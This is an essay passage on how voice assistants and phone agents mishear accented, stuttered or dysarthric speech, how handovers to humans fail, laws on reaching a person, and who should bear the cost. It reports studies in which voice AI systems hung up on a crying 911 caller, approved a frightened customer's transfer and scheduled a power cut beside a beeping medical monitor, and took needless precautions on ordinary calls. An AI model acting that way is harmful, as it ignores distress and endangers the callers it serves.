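Several participants were surprised that a voice device could already understand their speech. One had always avoided voice devices, and another said "I could have been doing this all along". A fallback that takes over automatically could keep such users from finding out that they no longer need it. However, the results come from short, predictable commands and from people who also use American Sign Language and chose to take part in a study of speech, so they are weak evidence about dictation or about deaf people in general.

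### Who pays for a longer pause

Making a system wait longer before it replies can also keep it usable, but it slows the conversation for everyone. Many voice agents treat a silence of a fixed length as the end of a turn. Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025), in *Everything Counts*, conclude that ChatGPT's voice mode did so at the time. OpenAI lets developers adjust that length, but people using the finished app may not be able to.

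A short limit on pauses is hardest on people whose speech contains long silences. *AphaVoice* (2026) cites research in which silence made up about 61% of non-fluent aphasic speech and 21% of healthy people's speech. Rudaz and colleagues also cite work on making voice assistants usable for people with dementia, in which the assistant often started talking when the speaker paused briefly mid-sentence.

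*When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used almost two hours of Turkish video calls to estimate how long a voice agent must wait before speaking. An agent with a fixed time limit would have to wait 1.38 seconds after every finished turn to interrupt no more than one pause in ten. Adding a language model to judge whether the speaker's words sounded complete shortened the wait by only about 0.1 seconds, partly because people often pause after a clause that could have ended their turn. This was a simulation with six speakers, so the exact figures may not carry over to other languages or to phone calls.

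*Next-Turn* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a newer detector. When the detector processed more audio before deciding, early interruptions fell from 5.0% to 1.2%, but the average delay doubled from 0.37 to 0.74 seconds. Over 100 turns, that is about four fewer interruptions and 37 more seconds of waiting, or roughly ten extra seconds for each interruption avoided.

Whether that is a good bargain depends on the speaker. If a longer limit adds *t* seconds to each turn and lowers the chance of an interruption by *d*, and each interruption costs the speaker *c* seconds, then the longer limit saves time when

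*d* × *c* > *t*

If the system never interrupts a fluent speaker, *d* is zero and any extra wait is a loss. For the people who stutter in Apple's test, *d* was much larger, so a longer wait could be worthwhile.

The longer limit can be worthwhile even if most callers gain nothing from it. Suppose 100 people each make a ten-turn call to a surgery, and an extra second per turn lets five of them finish who would otherwise have hung up. Together the callers spend 1,000 more seconds on the phone, which can look wasteful because 950 of those seconds fall on people who gain nothing. But if the surgery chooses the shorter limit to keep calls brief, five people hang up without an appointment so that the other 95 can each save ten seconds.

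If users can set the limit, only those who want a longer wait get one. This works on a personal phone, but someone ringing an unfamiliar company has no settings menu. A limit set by the user can also fail people whose speech varies. CANAXESS points out that someone may speak fluently at home and pause much more under pressure, so a limit chosen at home may be too short for a call to the bank.

The November 2026 test of three voice agents shows how much else matters besides the limit. Popoca Moran and colleagues left each agent on its default settings and compared 77 calls per agent:

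| | Pipecat | LiveKit | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence needed to end a stretch of speech | 0.2 seconds | 0.55 seconds | Not published |
| Times the agent split a line in the middle | 513 | 43 | Not measurable |
| Median wait for a reply | 2.62 seconds | 3.09 seconds | 2.44 seconds |
| WER | 6.0% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| Error rate on amounts of money | 13.0% | 12.6% | 2.9% |

Pipecat's shorter limit produced 12 times as many splits as LiveKit's, but most were harmless because Pipecat saved what the speaker had said and joined the pieces before replying. The two voices overlapped only once in 77 calls. LiveKit replied more slowly mainly because it sent sound to a distant server and back. Without that trip, the two systems were about equally fast. In 31.2% of replies, though, LiveKit classified the trucker's turn as unfinished and needlessly waited its maximum of 2.5 seconds instead of the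 usual 0.6.

One of the researchers spoke all the lines into a headset. These lines can't show what would happen to a caller who blocks for three seconds, which is longer than even LiveKit's maximum. For that caller, the number of splits would matter much less than whether the agent started talking before he could go on.

### When the line is bad

Noise and dropouts cause failures even for people whose speech a recogniser normally recognises. Besides the clean-audio tests described earlier, Ginjala and colleagues tested nine models on two collections of recordings that they had damaged by adding background noise, echo or silence, or by blanking out chunks of speech. They applied each of these four kinds of damage at three levels of severity, for a total of 216 runs.

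When they blanked out 30% of the audio, the ratio between the WER of the worst-served and best-served ethnic groups shrank for every model, to between 36% and 79% of its value on clean recordings. But the overall WER of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the most accurate model on the clean recordings, rose from 4.7% to 33.9%. A ratio can also shrink while the gap in percentage points grows. If two groups' error rates rise from 3% and 9% to 30% and 40%, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.3, but the gap widens from 6 points to 10.

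Added silence had the opposite effect on some accents. When the researchers inserted a silence a quarter as long as the recording, the ratio between accents in Whisper-small's word error rate (WER) grew by a factor of 4.64, from 3.2 to 15. The WER for African accents rose from about 20% to about 85%, while the rate for Canadian accents barely changed. This was the most extreme result of the 216 runs, and it rests on only 51 recordings of African accents. With longer silences the ratio went almost back to normal, so the result doesn't show that pauses generally widen the accent gap this much.

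Silence can also change which speakers are worst off. With the longest silences, Whisper-large-v3's word error rate for Indian accents fell from about 19% to 15%, apparently because the silence broke up the model's repeating loops. The rate for accents from England rose from about 8% to 30%. A company that had prepared a fallback only for its Indian callers would have left callers from England without one, even though they now had the higher error rate.

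The result for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B is less dramatic but probably more useful to a buyer. On clean recordings, it performed the most evenly across accents of the nine models. With moderate background noise, its WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and fell slightly, from 4.6% to 3.9%, for Canadian ones, widening the gap from 3.2 to 7.4 percentage points. Even performance on clean recordings is therefore weak evidence that a system will work equally well for callers in noisy places. The researchers tested one kind of audio damage at a time on read or prompted speech, while real calls often combine several.

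*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tasks voice agents completed rather than how many words they got wrong. Simulated customers with synthetic voices called agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI about matters such as returning a purchase or changing a flight. With clear American voices, the agents completed 31% to 51% of 278 tasks. With varied accents, noise and interruptions combined, they completed 26% to 38%. A text-only model completed 85%. xAI's agent did best with the clear American voices, but accents alone cut its performance by 38%, while they hardly affected Google's.

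The agents already had instructions to ask customers to spell their names, and to ask again if an identity check failed. But a customer spells her name in the same accent and over the same noisy line that made the agent mishear it. Using a text message or a keypad instead would avoid both problems.

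## Handing over to a human

A caller who can't use the pharmacy's speech, keypad or text message options needs the line to transfer him to a person. Passing a case from a system to a human, known as escalation, has several parts, and if any of them fails, the caller again has to do the work of adapting.

| Part | How it can fail | What the caller then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The system doesn't detect that the call is going wrong | Ask for a person |
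| Request | The system doesn't recognise the word "agent" | Say it again, or get somebody else to ring |
| Wait | The queue is long, or nobody calls back | Stay on the line or start again |
| Information passed on | The person gets nothing, or a wrong transcript | Explain everything again |
| Power to settle the matter | The person can only read from a script | Complain or give up |

### Asking for a person

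In *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, Elliott (2026) describes how Amy Pollick asked PayPal for help after hackers emptied her account. A chatbot offered to connect her to a person. She typed "Yes", and it repeated the offer. She typed "Yes" four times and never reached anyone. She got her $125 back two weeks later, after Elliott, a consumer advocate, contacted the company for her.

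Pollick was typing, so the chatbot can't have misheard her. On a voice line, the recogniser that failed to understand the caller's problem also has to recognise the request for a person. That request is often a single word, and the recognisers in Al-Ali and colleagues' tests got at least a third of single words wrong. A line that listens for only a few commands should do better, but it still won't help someone who blocks on the first sound of "agent" and runs out of time.

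A company can avoid the problem by letting callers press a key to reach a person, or by transferring anyone the system fails to understand twice. But some people can't press keys, and the system counts only the failures it flags, so the caller whose "sertraline" it misrecognized as "cetirizine" would never reach the limit.

A caller who reaches a human agent may have to start again. One of Elliott's readers objected to giving an agent his name, address and number when the company had already verified them that day. Repeating these details takes most people half a minute, but it could take up most of the call for someone with dysarthria.

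*Spain’s Support Law*, a guide for companies that use AI agents, recommends passing on a summary of the problem, the customer's identity and the steps already taken. But the summary comes from the same transcript that caused the trouble. If "cetirizine" appears there, the pharmacist has less reason to ask. The transcript may also affect how the pharmacist sees the caller, since *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that recognition errors in subtitles lower people's ratings of the speaker. Sending the recording too would let the pharmacist check the summary, but it would also give more people access to the caller's voice.

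Reaching a person doesn't help much if that person can't change anything. Another of Elliott's readers tried to correct a doctor's appointment, but the staff member kept repeating one phrase, so she took the wrong date. Some companies also charge for human help. Frontier Airlines charges up to $25 per passenger each way for assistance from an airport agent, and $35 for booking through one. Only passengers whom the automated options can serve are able to avoid these fees.

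### Noticing that something is wrong

Some people won't ask for a human, because they are frightened or have given up. The system then has to detect the problem on its own, which also requires perception.

In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested four voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba that take in speech directly. In one scenario, the system played an emergency dispatcher ringing back a 911 caller whose call had dropped. The caller said that it was an accident and everything was fine, but cried the whole time. A dispatcher should have someone check that the caller is safe. All four systems ended the call in all five runs, as they did when the caller sounded calm.

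Three of the four models that hung up could detect the caller's distress, so missing the crying does not explain why they ended the call. When the researchers played the caller's opening words and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed, these three answered yes far more often for the crying version than for the calm one. The fourth, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, could barely tell the two apart, answering yes all 20 times for the crying version and 15 times out of 20 for the calm one.

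Explicit instructions helped in one scenario and hardly at all in another. When the researchers told the systems not to end an emergency call on the caller's words alone if the voice suggested distress, they kept the line open in only one of 20 runs. In the other scenario, a frightened bank customer authorised a transfer of $8,400. The systems approved it in 19 of 20 runs, but with a similar instruction they escalated it in 15 of 20. A vaguer instruction, to pay attention to how the customer sounded, led OpenAI's system to escalate calm calls as often as frightened ones, three of five in each case.

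The voices were synthetic, and each condition had only five runs. The instructions described the emergency callback as "short, routine", which may have encouraged the systems to end the call. No human dispatchers took the same calls for comparison. However, five people who listened to the clips heard the intended emotion every time.

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) found the same tendency in a much larger test of 28 systems and 183 scenarios. When the sound of a call meant that the system should protect the caller, the systems still carried out the routine request 41% of the time. On ordinary calls, they took unnecessary precautions 12% of the time. A pipeline that read only a transcript did worse on both counts (58% and 15%), so hearing the audio helps somewhat. In one scenario, a customer agrees to have the electricity disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in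 the background. All four leading systems identified the beeping, but three scheduled the disconnection.

The kind of emotion also matters. After detecting a feeling in the voice, the four leading systems still followed the words alone in 6% of cases of acute alarm, such as panic or gasping, and in 52% of cases of quieter states, such as confusion, resignation or slurring. Someone who has repeated her postcode four times is more likely to sound resigned than panicked, so a trigger of this kind would often miss her.

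These calls were staged, but *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) used real ones, in which an automated agent rang eye patients to follow up on their care. About 59% of the patients' turns were only one or two words long, which gives software that reads a transcript very little to analyze. In 30 calls, human listeners marked 39 one-word turns as frustrated. Five language models that read the transcripts caught three or four of them.

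Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 of the 39 when it was given the audio and told to listen to how the patient spoke, and four when it was given the same audio with a neutral instruction. The study deliberately used calls that were likely to contain frustration, so its numbers don't show how common frustration is. But a patient whom the recogniser keeps mishearing may well cut her answers down to a single word, leaving almost no text for a transcript-based trigger to use.

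With AI image descriptions, the user usually has to decide when to bring in a human. Be My Eyes, an app for blind and low-vision people, offers both AI descriptions and video calls with sighted volunteers. Switching to a volunteer makes sense when the AI can't read a label or gives an absurd answer. If the answer is wrong but believable, the user has no reason to call anyone. Careful users can have a volunteer check everything important, but that takes longer and means showing a stranger their post and prescriptions.

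### Why companies avoid handovers

Answering calls takes up staff time, so companies have a reason to keep callers from reaching a person. The industry calls this deflection. *Spain's Support Law* advises companies to "treat deflection like a backlog" and automate responses to the 25 most common reasons for calling. The guide is little more than marketing. Its advice is reasonable, since it starts with simple requests and keeps a person available throughout, but problems arise when a company treats the number of deflected calls as a measure of success.

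Imagine that 1,000 people ring a company. The system solves the problem for 700 of them, 200 reach staff and 100 give up. The company's deflection rate, the share of callers who never reach staff, is 80%. If the company made staff easier to reach and all 100 got through, the rate would fall to 70% and the wage bill would rise, even though 100 more people got help. A manager with a deflection target therefore has an incentive not to make that change. People whom the recogniser understands poorly are more likely to give up, so they are overrepresented among the abandoned calls that count as successes. The South Yorkshire surgery's figures had a similar flaw, since they included the call from the woman who hung up in tears as an answered call.

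Doctorow (2026) argues in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots* that most large firms don't run customer service to serve customers. In a letter opposing the state's new law, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2026) counters that businesses don't want dissatisfied customers and that many already offer to call people back. The Chamber's argument is more convincing for a shop, whose customers can go elsewhere, than for a doctor's surgery or a water company. Even a shop may not notice the loss if the people it fails are a small share of its customers.

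How companies pay for the software can also change their incentive to hand over to a human. Zendesk, which sells customer service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A company that hands over a conversation therefore doesn't pay for both the AI and the person. But Zendesk earns nothing from a handover, which gives it a reason to improve the AI and also a reason to make human agents harder to reach. Whether Zendesk would profit from making agents hard to reach depends on how its contracts treat customers who give up.

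### Whether people hear better

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) cites a 2024 Ipsos survey in which 88% of respondents preferred to talk to a human and 85% said they usually needed one to solve their problem. Chatbots have improved since then. For someone whose speech the software gets wrong, though, a handover helps only if the human agent understands them better.

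*Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* (2026) gives some support for this. Siri and Google Assistant transcribed speakers of some first languages more accurately than others. Five human experts showed no such bias when they transcribed 40 spoken English test answers from speakers of Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Spanish, though a small bias would have been hard to detect in so few answers. Using experts also favoured the humans, because a new call-centre worker may never have heard a Korean accent.

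Working professionals did much worse in *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019), which tested 27 Philadelphia court reporters, who write down what people say in court, on sentences in African American English. The recordings were loud and clear, and each sentence played twice. The reporters all had to be certified as 95% accurate, but on average they got 82.9% of the words and 59.5% of the sentences right, according to Jones and Kalbfeld's own summary. For 31% of the sentences, the errors changed who did something, what they did, or when or where it happened.

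The errors often came from the grammar of AAE, in which a stressed "been" places an event well in the past. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) gives the example "That cop partner been got transferred", which one reporter took down as "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred". A speech recogniser that favours standard English could easily make the same mistake. Black court reporters were not significantly more accurate overall, although they may have been somewhat better at paraphrasing. Only about a quarter of the 27 reporters were Black, so the experiment could have missed a real difference.

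The researchers chose sentences with distinctive AAE grammar, so these error rates are probably higher than in ordinary testimony. The rates also don't show how the same reporters would have done on comparable sentences in standard English. *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English* (Walker, 2026) made that comparison for private transcription services. Human and AI transcription both produced more mistakes on Black English than on standard American English, and the mistakes often changed the meaning in ways that matter legally.

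The findings on second-language accents and on AAE are compatible. Someone with an accent from another language may pronounce words unusually but put them in an order that listeners expect. To understand "been got transferred", a listener has to know a rule of AAE that nobody had taught the court reporters. The reporters wanted to improve, and Jones has since helped to develop training for transcribers. Some of the reporters also assumed from the voices that the speakers were criminals, so a person may think less of a caller even after hearing every word correctly.

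A person's main advantage on the phone may be that she can ask questions. The court reporters had no chance to question the speaker, and in real courts they are under pressure not to interrupt. A pharmacist who hears something like "sertraline" can ask "Is that the one for depression?" and clear up the doubt in seconds. She can do this even if she hears no better than the software, provided she has time and suspects she misheard.

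Handing over to a human has limits too. Most strangers can't understand Paulo Condado, whose personal recogniser came up earlier, so a call-centre worker probably couldn't either. An agent who accepts text or is used to dysarthric speech might serve him better. Similarly, a local receptionist would probably understand a caller from Barnsley better than an agent who has never heard the accent. If a company promises "a human" without considering which one, the caller may still not be understood.

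### Laws on reaching a person

Several governments have decided that customers should be able to reach a human instead of an automated system, but their rules differ on how quickly and by what means.

| | California, AB 1609 | Spain, Law 10/2025 | US Congress, Keep Call Centers in America Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force since December 2025 | Bill in committee |
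| Companies covered | Revenue above $500 million | Basic services such as energy and transport, and large companies | Companies using call centres or AI for customer service |
| Time limit | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Three minutes on average for 95% of requests | Immediate transfer |
| How to ask | Commands, prompts, menus or speech | At any point, from the main menu on | A voice command such as "agent", where possible (House version) |

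California's law changed in the legislature in ways that matter to callers whom a system can't understand. Under the April version, if a chatbot answered the phone, the company would have had to try to provide a person within 15 minutes of the call. Under the final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), the 15 minutes run from the customer's request, so they may never start if the system doesn't recognise the request. The final law also omits a provision that let customers choose to deal with the agent by text, email or phone, which would have helped people who find speaking difficult.

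A company complies if customers can ask through "commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections, or verbal requests". The word "or" seems to allow a line that accepts only speech. A prosecutor could argue that if such a line can't recognise a customer's words, it doesn't let her ask. But only public prosecutors can enforce the law, not customers, and the company need only show a good-faith effort. The law also exempts hospitals' communications about care, including appointment scheduling, and few doctors' practices exceed its $500 million revenue threshold. It probably wouldn't help a Californian in the same position as the woman in South Yorkshire.

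Spanish law lets companies use AI in customer service but requires them to offer personal attention from trained staff to customers who want it (BOE, the official gazette, 2025). The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) says answering machines can't be the only form of customer service. Another firm, Garrigues, adds that customers must be able to ask for a person at any point in an automated call. The deadline for complying is less clear, since the law's preamble mentions six months to adapt, while Savko (2026), in *Spain bans chatbot-only support, sets a 3-minute reply rule*, gives 28 December 2026.

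The Spanish target can also leave out people whom the system doesn't understand. Suppose 1,000 callers ask for a person and the system fails to recognise 50 of the requests. If staff answer 910 of the other 950 in time, the company's records show 95.8%, which meets the target. The true figure is 91% when the 50 callers missing from the records are included.

The American bill has made little progress. Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced it in July 2025. It was referred to committee the same day, and the legislation tracker LegiPlex lists no Senate action since. According to congress.wiki's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025), the bill would require companies to disclose their use of AI and transfer customers on request to a person in the United States. The bill is partly about protecting jobs, and an agent in the United States won't necessarily understand the caller.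 Philadelphia's court reporters worked in the same city as many of the people they misheard. *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* (Wilson, 2026) reports that shoppers will soon be able to ask for a person under new EU rules.

Few of these rules deal with what the person can do. A separate Colorado law, which takes effect in January 2027, comes closest. It lets people ask for "meaningful" human review after an algorithm makes a consequential decision against them, and Elliott explains that the reviewer must be able to overturn the decision. The law covers areas like credit, housing and jobs, so it would not have helped Pollick recover her $125.

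Business groups object mainly to the cost. CalChamber warned that an earlier version of the California law, which set a five-minute limit, could force companies to hire hundreds of call-centre workers each and pass the expense on to customers. It also argued that agents under time pressure would make more mistakes, particularly with complicated requests or language barriers. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) likewise called the time limits too rigid. Legislators then extended the limit to 15 minutes, required only a good-faith effort and dropped the duty to open a phone line.

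The worry about rushed agents deserves attention, because people with unfamiliar accents or speech disabilities often need longer calls. But the final law limits how long customers wait, not how long they talk. A company with enough staff can meet that limit without hurrying anyone, so the argument returns to the cost of staff. Elliott answers that customers like Pollick already lose money and time to the failures.

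A company's staffing cost depends on how many callers ask for a person. Suppose a company gets 10,000 calls a day, and each would take an agent ten minutes. If only the 5% whom the system fails get through, the company needs about 12 agents working seven hours each. If the 88% who prefer a human all ask for one, it needs about 210. To keep the cost near the lower figure, the company has to identify the callers its system is failing, who are also the ones whose speech it recognizes least accurately. Letting every caller press a key to reach an agent costs more, but it works for anyone who can press it, however poorly the system recognizes their speech.

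## Who ought to bear the cost

Employing staff costs a company money, but without them some callers lose time, become distressed or don't get the appointment they rang for. Error rates and wage bills help measure these burdens, but they don't settle who ought to bear them. There are five arguments about who should, and they don't all lead to the same answer.

Even if the user has to do the work of adapting, it doesn't follow that the user should bear the cost. Only Paulo Condado could record his own voice, but somebody else could have paid him for the hours it took, as the Speech Accessibility Project pays its contributors.

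### Users should adapt

People adjust to every tool and listener. They learn to type, and they speak up for a grandfather who is going deaf. Adjusting to a speech recogniser usually takes a few seconds. Someone who can solve a problem in a few seconds shouldn't expect a company to spend millions on it, so users should adapt to the software.

The argument that users should adapt because it takes little effort is convincing for a fluent speaker whose phone mishears her once a week, but adapting is hard for many other people. Most people need roughly the same practice to learn a keyboard, whereas with a speech recogniser some users barely have to adjust and others have to adjust a great deal. Those who have to adjust most are often the least able to change how they speak.

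Some of the cost is also invisible. Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić review research on masking, in which people with atypical speech hide it by scripting conversations, constantly monitoring themselves and anticipating how listeners will react. They link masking to anxiety, exhaustion and withdrawal from work that involves talking. Much of this research concerns human listeners, and people may feel less judged by a phone than by an interviewer, so masking for a machine could do less harm.

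A defender of the argument can instead make a narrower claim, that users should make whatever adjustments really are easy for them. That seems right, since nobody needs to retrain a speech recogniser to understand a man talking with his mouth full. But the narrower claim doesn't settle who should adapt when a woman has dysarthria, or when someone has to make a small adjustment thirty times a day.

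### The cheapest way to avoid the error

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and preventing them. People have more reason to prevent an accident if they will have to pay for it, so the law should place the cost on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. If a perception failure is a kind of small accident, the same reasoning applies to it.

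The developer can usually prevent errors at the lowest total cost, because one change to a recogniser reaches all its users. Suppose 20,000 people each lose an hour a year to an error gap, and an hour is worth $15. Their combined loss is $300,000 a year. If the developer can close the gap for $200,000 a year, users and developer together are $100,000 a year better off. No single user would pay $200,000 to save $15, and 20,000 strangers can't easily pool the money.

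Sometimes the organisation that bought the system can act more cheaply. A surgery knows the local street names, and it can add a keypad option or lengthen the pause before the system replies. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff restated the test as the question of who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. A caller rarely is, because she never sees the error rates and can't change the settings.

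Adding up costs in this way can leave small groups without help. Suppose 100 people with severe dysarthria each lose 20 hours a year to the same software. Their combined loss is $30,000, so a $200,000 fix would cost more than it saved, even though each loses 20 times as much as a member of the larger group. Valuing time by what people earn makes this worse, because disabled people earn less on average.

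Calabresi partly anticipated the problem by treating justice as a limit on cost-cutting, so an arrangement could be cheap and still be unacceptable. There may also be a cheaper fix, such as a direct line to a receptionist trained to understand dysarthric speech, which might cost $20,000 a year and spare the 100 people most of their trouble. The test is a good guide to who should act, but deciding whose losses are worth preventing requires another principle as well.

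### Paying out of the savings

A company that replaces receptionists with software saves their wages, but some of their work remains. Receptionists used to ask "Sorry, which street?" when an address was unclear, and now the caller has to sort out the confusion alone. Someone who gains by moving work onto people who never agreed to it ought to use the gain to put things right, so the company should pay for the failures out of what it saves.

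Suppose software saves a surgery £40,000 a year on reception. A part-time receptionist for the callers it fails might cost £12,000, which would leave the surgery £28,000 better off. If a usable alternative for those callers cost more than £40,000, the apparent saving would only be a cost moved from the surgery to its patients.

The savings don't always stay with the company. A surgery may spend them on a nurse, and a shop with many competitors may have to cut its prices. Many patients in South Yorkshire also prefer Emma to the old queue. So the people who benefit may be other patients and customers, some of them no richer than the caller who couldn't get through.

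That complicates the question of who should contribute, but it doesn't justify leaving the burden with a caller who gained nothing. The surgery can first pay for a way for everyone to get through, then use what remains to hire its nurse. A more serious limit is that the argument applies only where software took over somebody's job. Few households ever paid a person to put on music, so the argument has little relevance to a music speaker.

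### A mismatch between person and design

The same wheelchair user who can't enter a building with steps can enter one with a ramp. In 1976 a British group, the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, used this kind of observation to separate impairment, a feature of someone's body, from disability, the restriction that society adds. The sociologist Mike Oliver later named this the social model of disability. Tang and colleagues describe a similar view in more recent disability scholarship, the view that people become disabled through their surroundings, including buildings, medical systems and other people's attitudes.

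Applied to speech, the argument is that the design should change. A perception failure comes from a mismatch between how someone talks and the speech the system was designed to recognize, and changing either could remove the mismatch. The designers chose what the system recognizes and can change it, whereas the speaker often can't change her speech and has done nothing wrong by speaking as she does.

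The accessibility researcher Jacob Wobbrock and his colleagues turned a similar idea into a method, ability-based design, in 2011. Designers begin with what a person can do and fit the system to it. One of its principles is that designers should respond to poor performance by changing the system, not the user. One example, SUPPLE, measured how well someone could point, click and drag, then arranged the buttons on the screen to suit. A phone line built this way would learn how long a caller tends to pause, instead of advising her to speak without stopping.

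Tom Shakespeare, a disabled sociologist, has objected that the social model attributes too much to people's surroundings. Impairments can limit people even in well-designed surroundings, and people's needs conflict. Dropped kerbs help wheelchair users, but blind people may rely on a kerb to tell where the road begins. A speech system that waits long enough for someone who blocks when they stutter will annoy somebody else. Speaking may exhaust someone with dysarthria even if the software recognises every word.

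The argument holds even if the design causes only part of the difficulty. Personal settings resolve some of the conflicts, and a man who finds speaking exhausting can type if the system lets him. But deciding that the design should change doesn't settle who bears the burden, since a personal recogniser is a design change that takes hours of the user's time. Tang and colleagues add that developers should make sure human help is available when the AI fails.

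None of the premises depends on the speaker having an impairment, so they apply equally to someone with a strong Scottish accent. Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić want society to treat all speech diversity as an issue of equity, "not accommodation". An accommodation is typically an exception made for a person who doesn't fit, often after she has asked for it. Equity, as they use the word, would mean designing for her from the start, so that she doesn't have to ask.

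### Sharing the cost between language groups

When English becomes the common language of a meeting, people who grew up speaking it get the benefit for nothing. Everyone else has spent years learning it. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs considers this unfair, because both groups gain from being able to talk to each other but only one has paid. In his work on linguistic justice, he proposed that each group should contribute in proportion to what it gains:

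cost to group A ÷ benefit to group A = cost to group B ÷ benefit to group B

Suppose a speech recogniser is worth $200,000 a year to speakers of the standard variety and would be worth $100,000 a year to speakers of a dialect if it understood them. Making it understand the dialect costs $60,000. Under this rule the first group would contribute $40,000 and the second $20,000, so each would pay a fifth of what it gains. At present the dialect speakers may do all the adapting, by changing how they talk.

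A company can share costs among all its customers by including them in the price, without sorting anyone by accent. NCHPAD, an American centre on disability and physical activity, suggests that recreation providers raise everyone's admission by perhaps $1 and use the money for interpreters and other aids. A company with two million users could raise $200,000 by charging each of them an extra ten cents a year.

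The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a reason to doubt that people owe anything for benefits they didn't ask for. If your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street, he argued, you don't have to give up a day to run it just because you enjoyed listening. By the same reasoning, speakers of mainstream American English may owe nothing for the benefit they get from speech recognisers trained on their voices, since they didn't ask for that training.

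Nozick's objection has less force when people choose to buy the product. A customer who pays for a phone already helps to pay for features that other people need, and including them in the price doesn't imply that she did anything wrong. The comparison with learning English is weak for a different reason: English is useful elsewhere, whereas flattening your voice for a machine only gets that one request understood. This gives the person who flattens her voice a stronger claim to a contribution. Van Parijs also thinks linguistic justice requires equal respect for people's languages, which sharing the costs can't provide.

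### A speaker, a benefits line and a free tool

The arguments are easier to compare in particular cases. Suppose three systems mishear the same woman, who has a strong accent: a smart speaker that someone bought to play music, a phone line that people have to use to claim welfare benefits, and a free captioning program that volunteers wrote.

| | Music speaker | Benefits phone line | Volunteers' program |
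|---|---|---|---|
| Can she refuse to use it? | Yes | No | Usually |
| What does she lose if it fails? | A song | Possibly her rent | Depends what she uses it for |
| What else can she do? | Tap her phone | Only what the agency offers | Pay for another program |
| Who should bear most of the cost? | The developer, apart from the odd repeat | The agency | Any organisation that relies on it |

The argument that users should adapt is strongest for the music speaker. Repeating the name of a song now and then is a small inconvenience, and the user chose to buy the speaker. Under Calabresi's test, the developer still has a duty, because it sells many speakers and could spread the cost of better training over all of them. The user's freedom to choose also counts for less if every brand mishears her, since returning the speaker wouldn't let her buy one that works.

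In the case of the benefits line, nearly every argument supports making the agency bear the cost. The woman can't go to another provider, and she could lose far more from a mistake than the agency would spend on a second way to reach it. If the agency has cut staff, it can draw on those savings. Paying from taxes also shares the cost among people who were never misheard, much as Van Parijs would want. The agency could reasonably ask her to spell an unusual street name, but not to depend on her cousin to make the call.

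The volunteers' program is a harder case. The volunteers may be the only people who can repair the code, so Calabresi's test seems to place the burden on them. But they earn nothing from the program, and if they had to pay for every error they would probably withdraw it, leaving her with nothing. They do owe users a warning about whose speech the program handles badly, since giving one takes almost no effort. Grants or donations could pay for better recordings.

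Who should bear the burden depends on the circumstances. If the benefits agency adopts the volunteers' program, the burden falls on the agency, because it is requiring people to use the program. If a man who can't use his hands relies on the music speaker to turn on the lights and call for help, a failure can leave him in the dark or without help, which is much worse than missing a song. The developer then has much stronger reasons to make the speaker recognize his speech, even though it sold him the same speaker as everyone else.

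### Reasonable accommodation in the United States

American disability law comes closest to the view that the design should change. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990, an employer must make reasonable accommodations, which are changes that let a disabled person apply for a job or do it, unless they would cause undue hardship. Businesses that serve the public have a similar duty to their customers. *Specific Requirements*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires them to make reasonable modifications to their policies and provide aids such as captioning or interpreters.

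A business can refuse a modification that would fundamentally alter what it offers, or an aid that would be an undue burden, which the regulations define as "significant difficulty or expense". The main factors are the cost of the aid and the organisation's resources, so a group of volunteers would reach an undue burden at a much lower cost than a bank would. The number of people who would benefit isn't a listed factor, so a large company can't refuse an aid just because few customers need it. That protects the 100 people with dysarthria who would go without if the decision rested on a simple sum of costs.

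Businesses and public bodies may not charge disabled people extra for the measures the law requires. Corada's *ADA Title II Action Guide for State and Local Governments* gives the example of a county that runs a $50 course in bicycle repair and plans to charge a deaf student $250 because she needs an interpreter. The county can't charge her more than $50. The rule applies even to small fees. According to ILRU's *Public Entities*, an appeals court ruled in 2006 that Missouri's $2 fee for a disabled parking placard was an unlawful surcharge.

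The organisation can recover the money from all its customers. Corada's *28 CFR Part 36 Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* records that when the government proposed to ban surcharges for service animals, several commenters argued that businesses should treat the expense as an ordinary cost and pass it on to all customers. The surcharge rule thus forbids making users adapt by paying, but allows the cost to be shared.

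But the rule covers charges, not time or effort. A bank that makes a customer with dysarthria repeat himself for twenty minutes hasn't charged him anything. According to the government's commentary on the same regulation, which Corada reproduces, the regulation also bars policies that unnecessarily place burdens on disabled people and not on others, such as requiring them to bring an attendant. A lawyer could argue that a phone line with no alternative to speech does this. The regulation also explicitly prohibits a business from requiring a disabled customer to bring someone to interpret.

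Another rule, eCFR's *Telecommunications*, requires the automated phone lines of state and local bodies to "provide effective real-time communication" with people who use aids or relay services, in which an operator passes messages between the caller and the other party. In one such service, a trained operator repeats the words of a caller with a speech disability. Private businesses have a matching duty for their automated lines.

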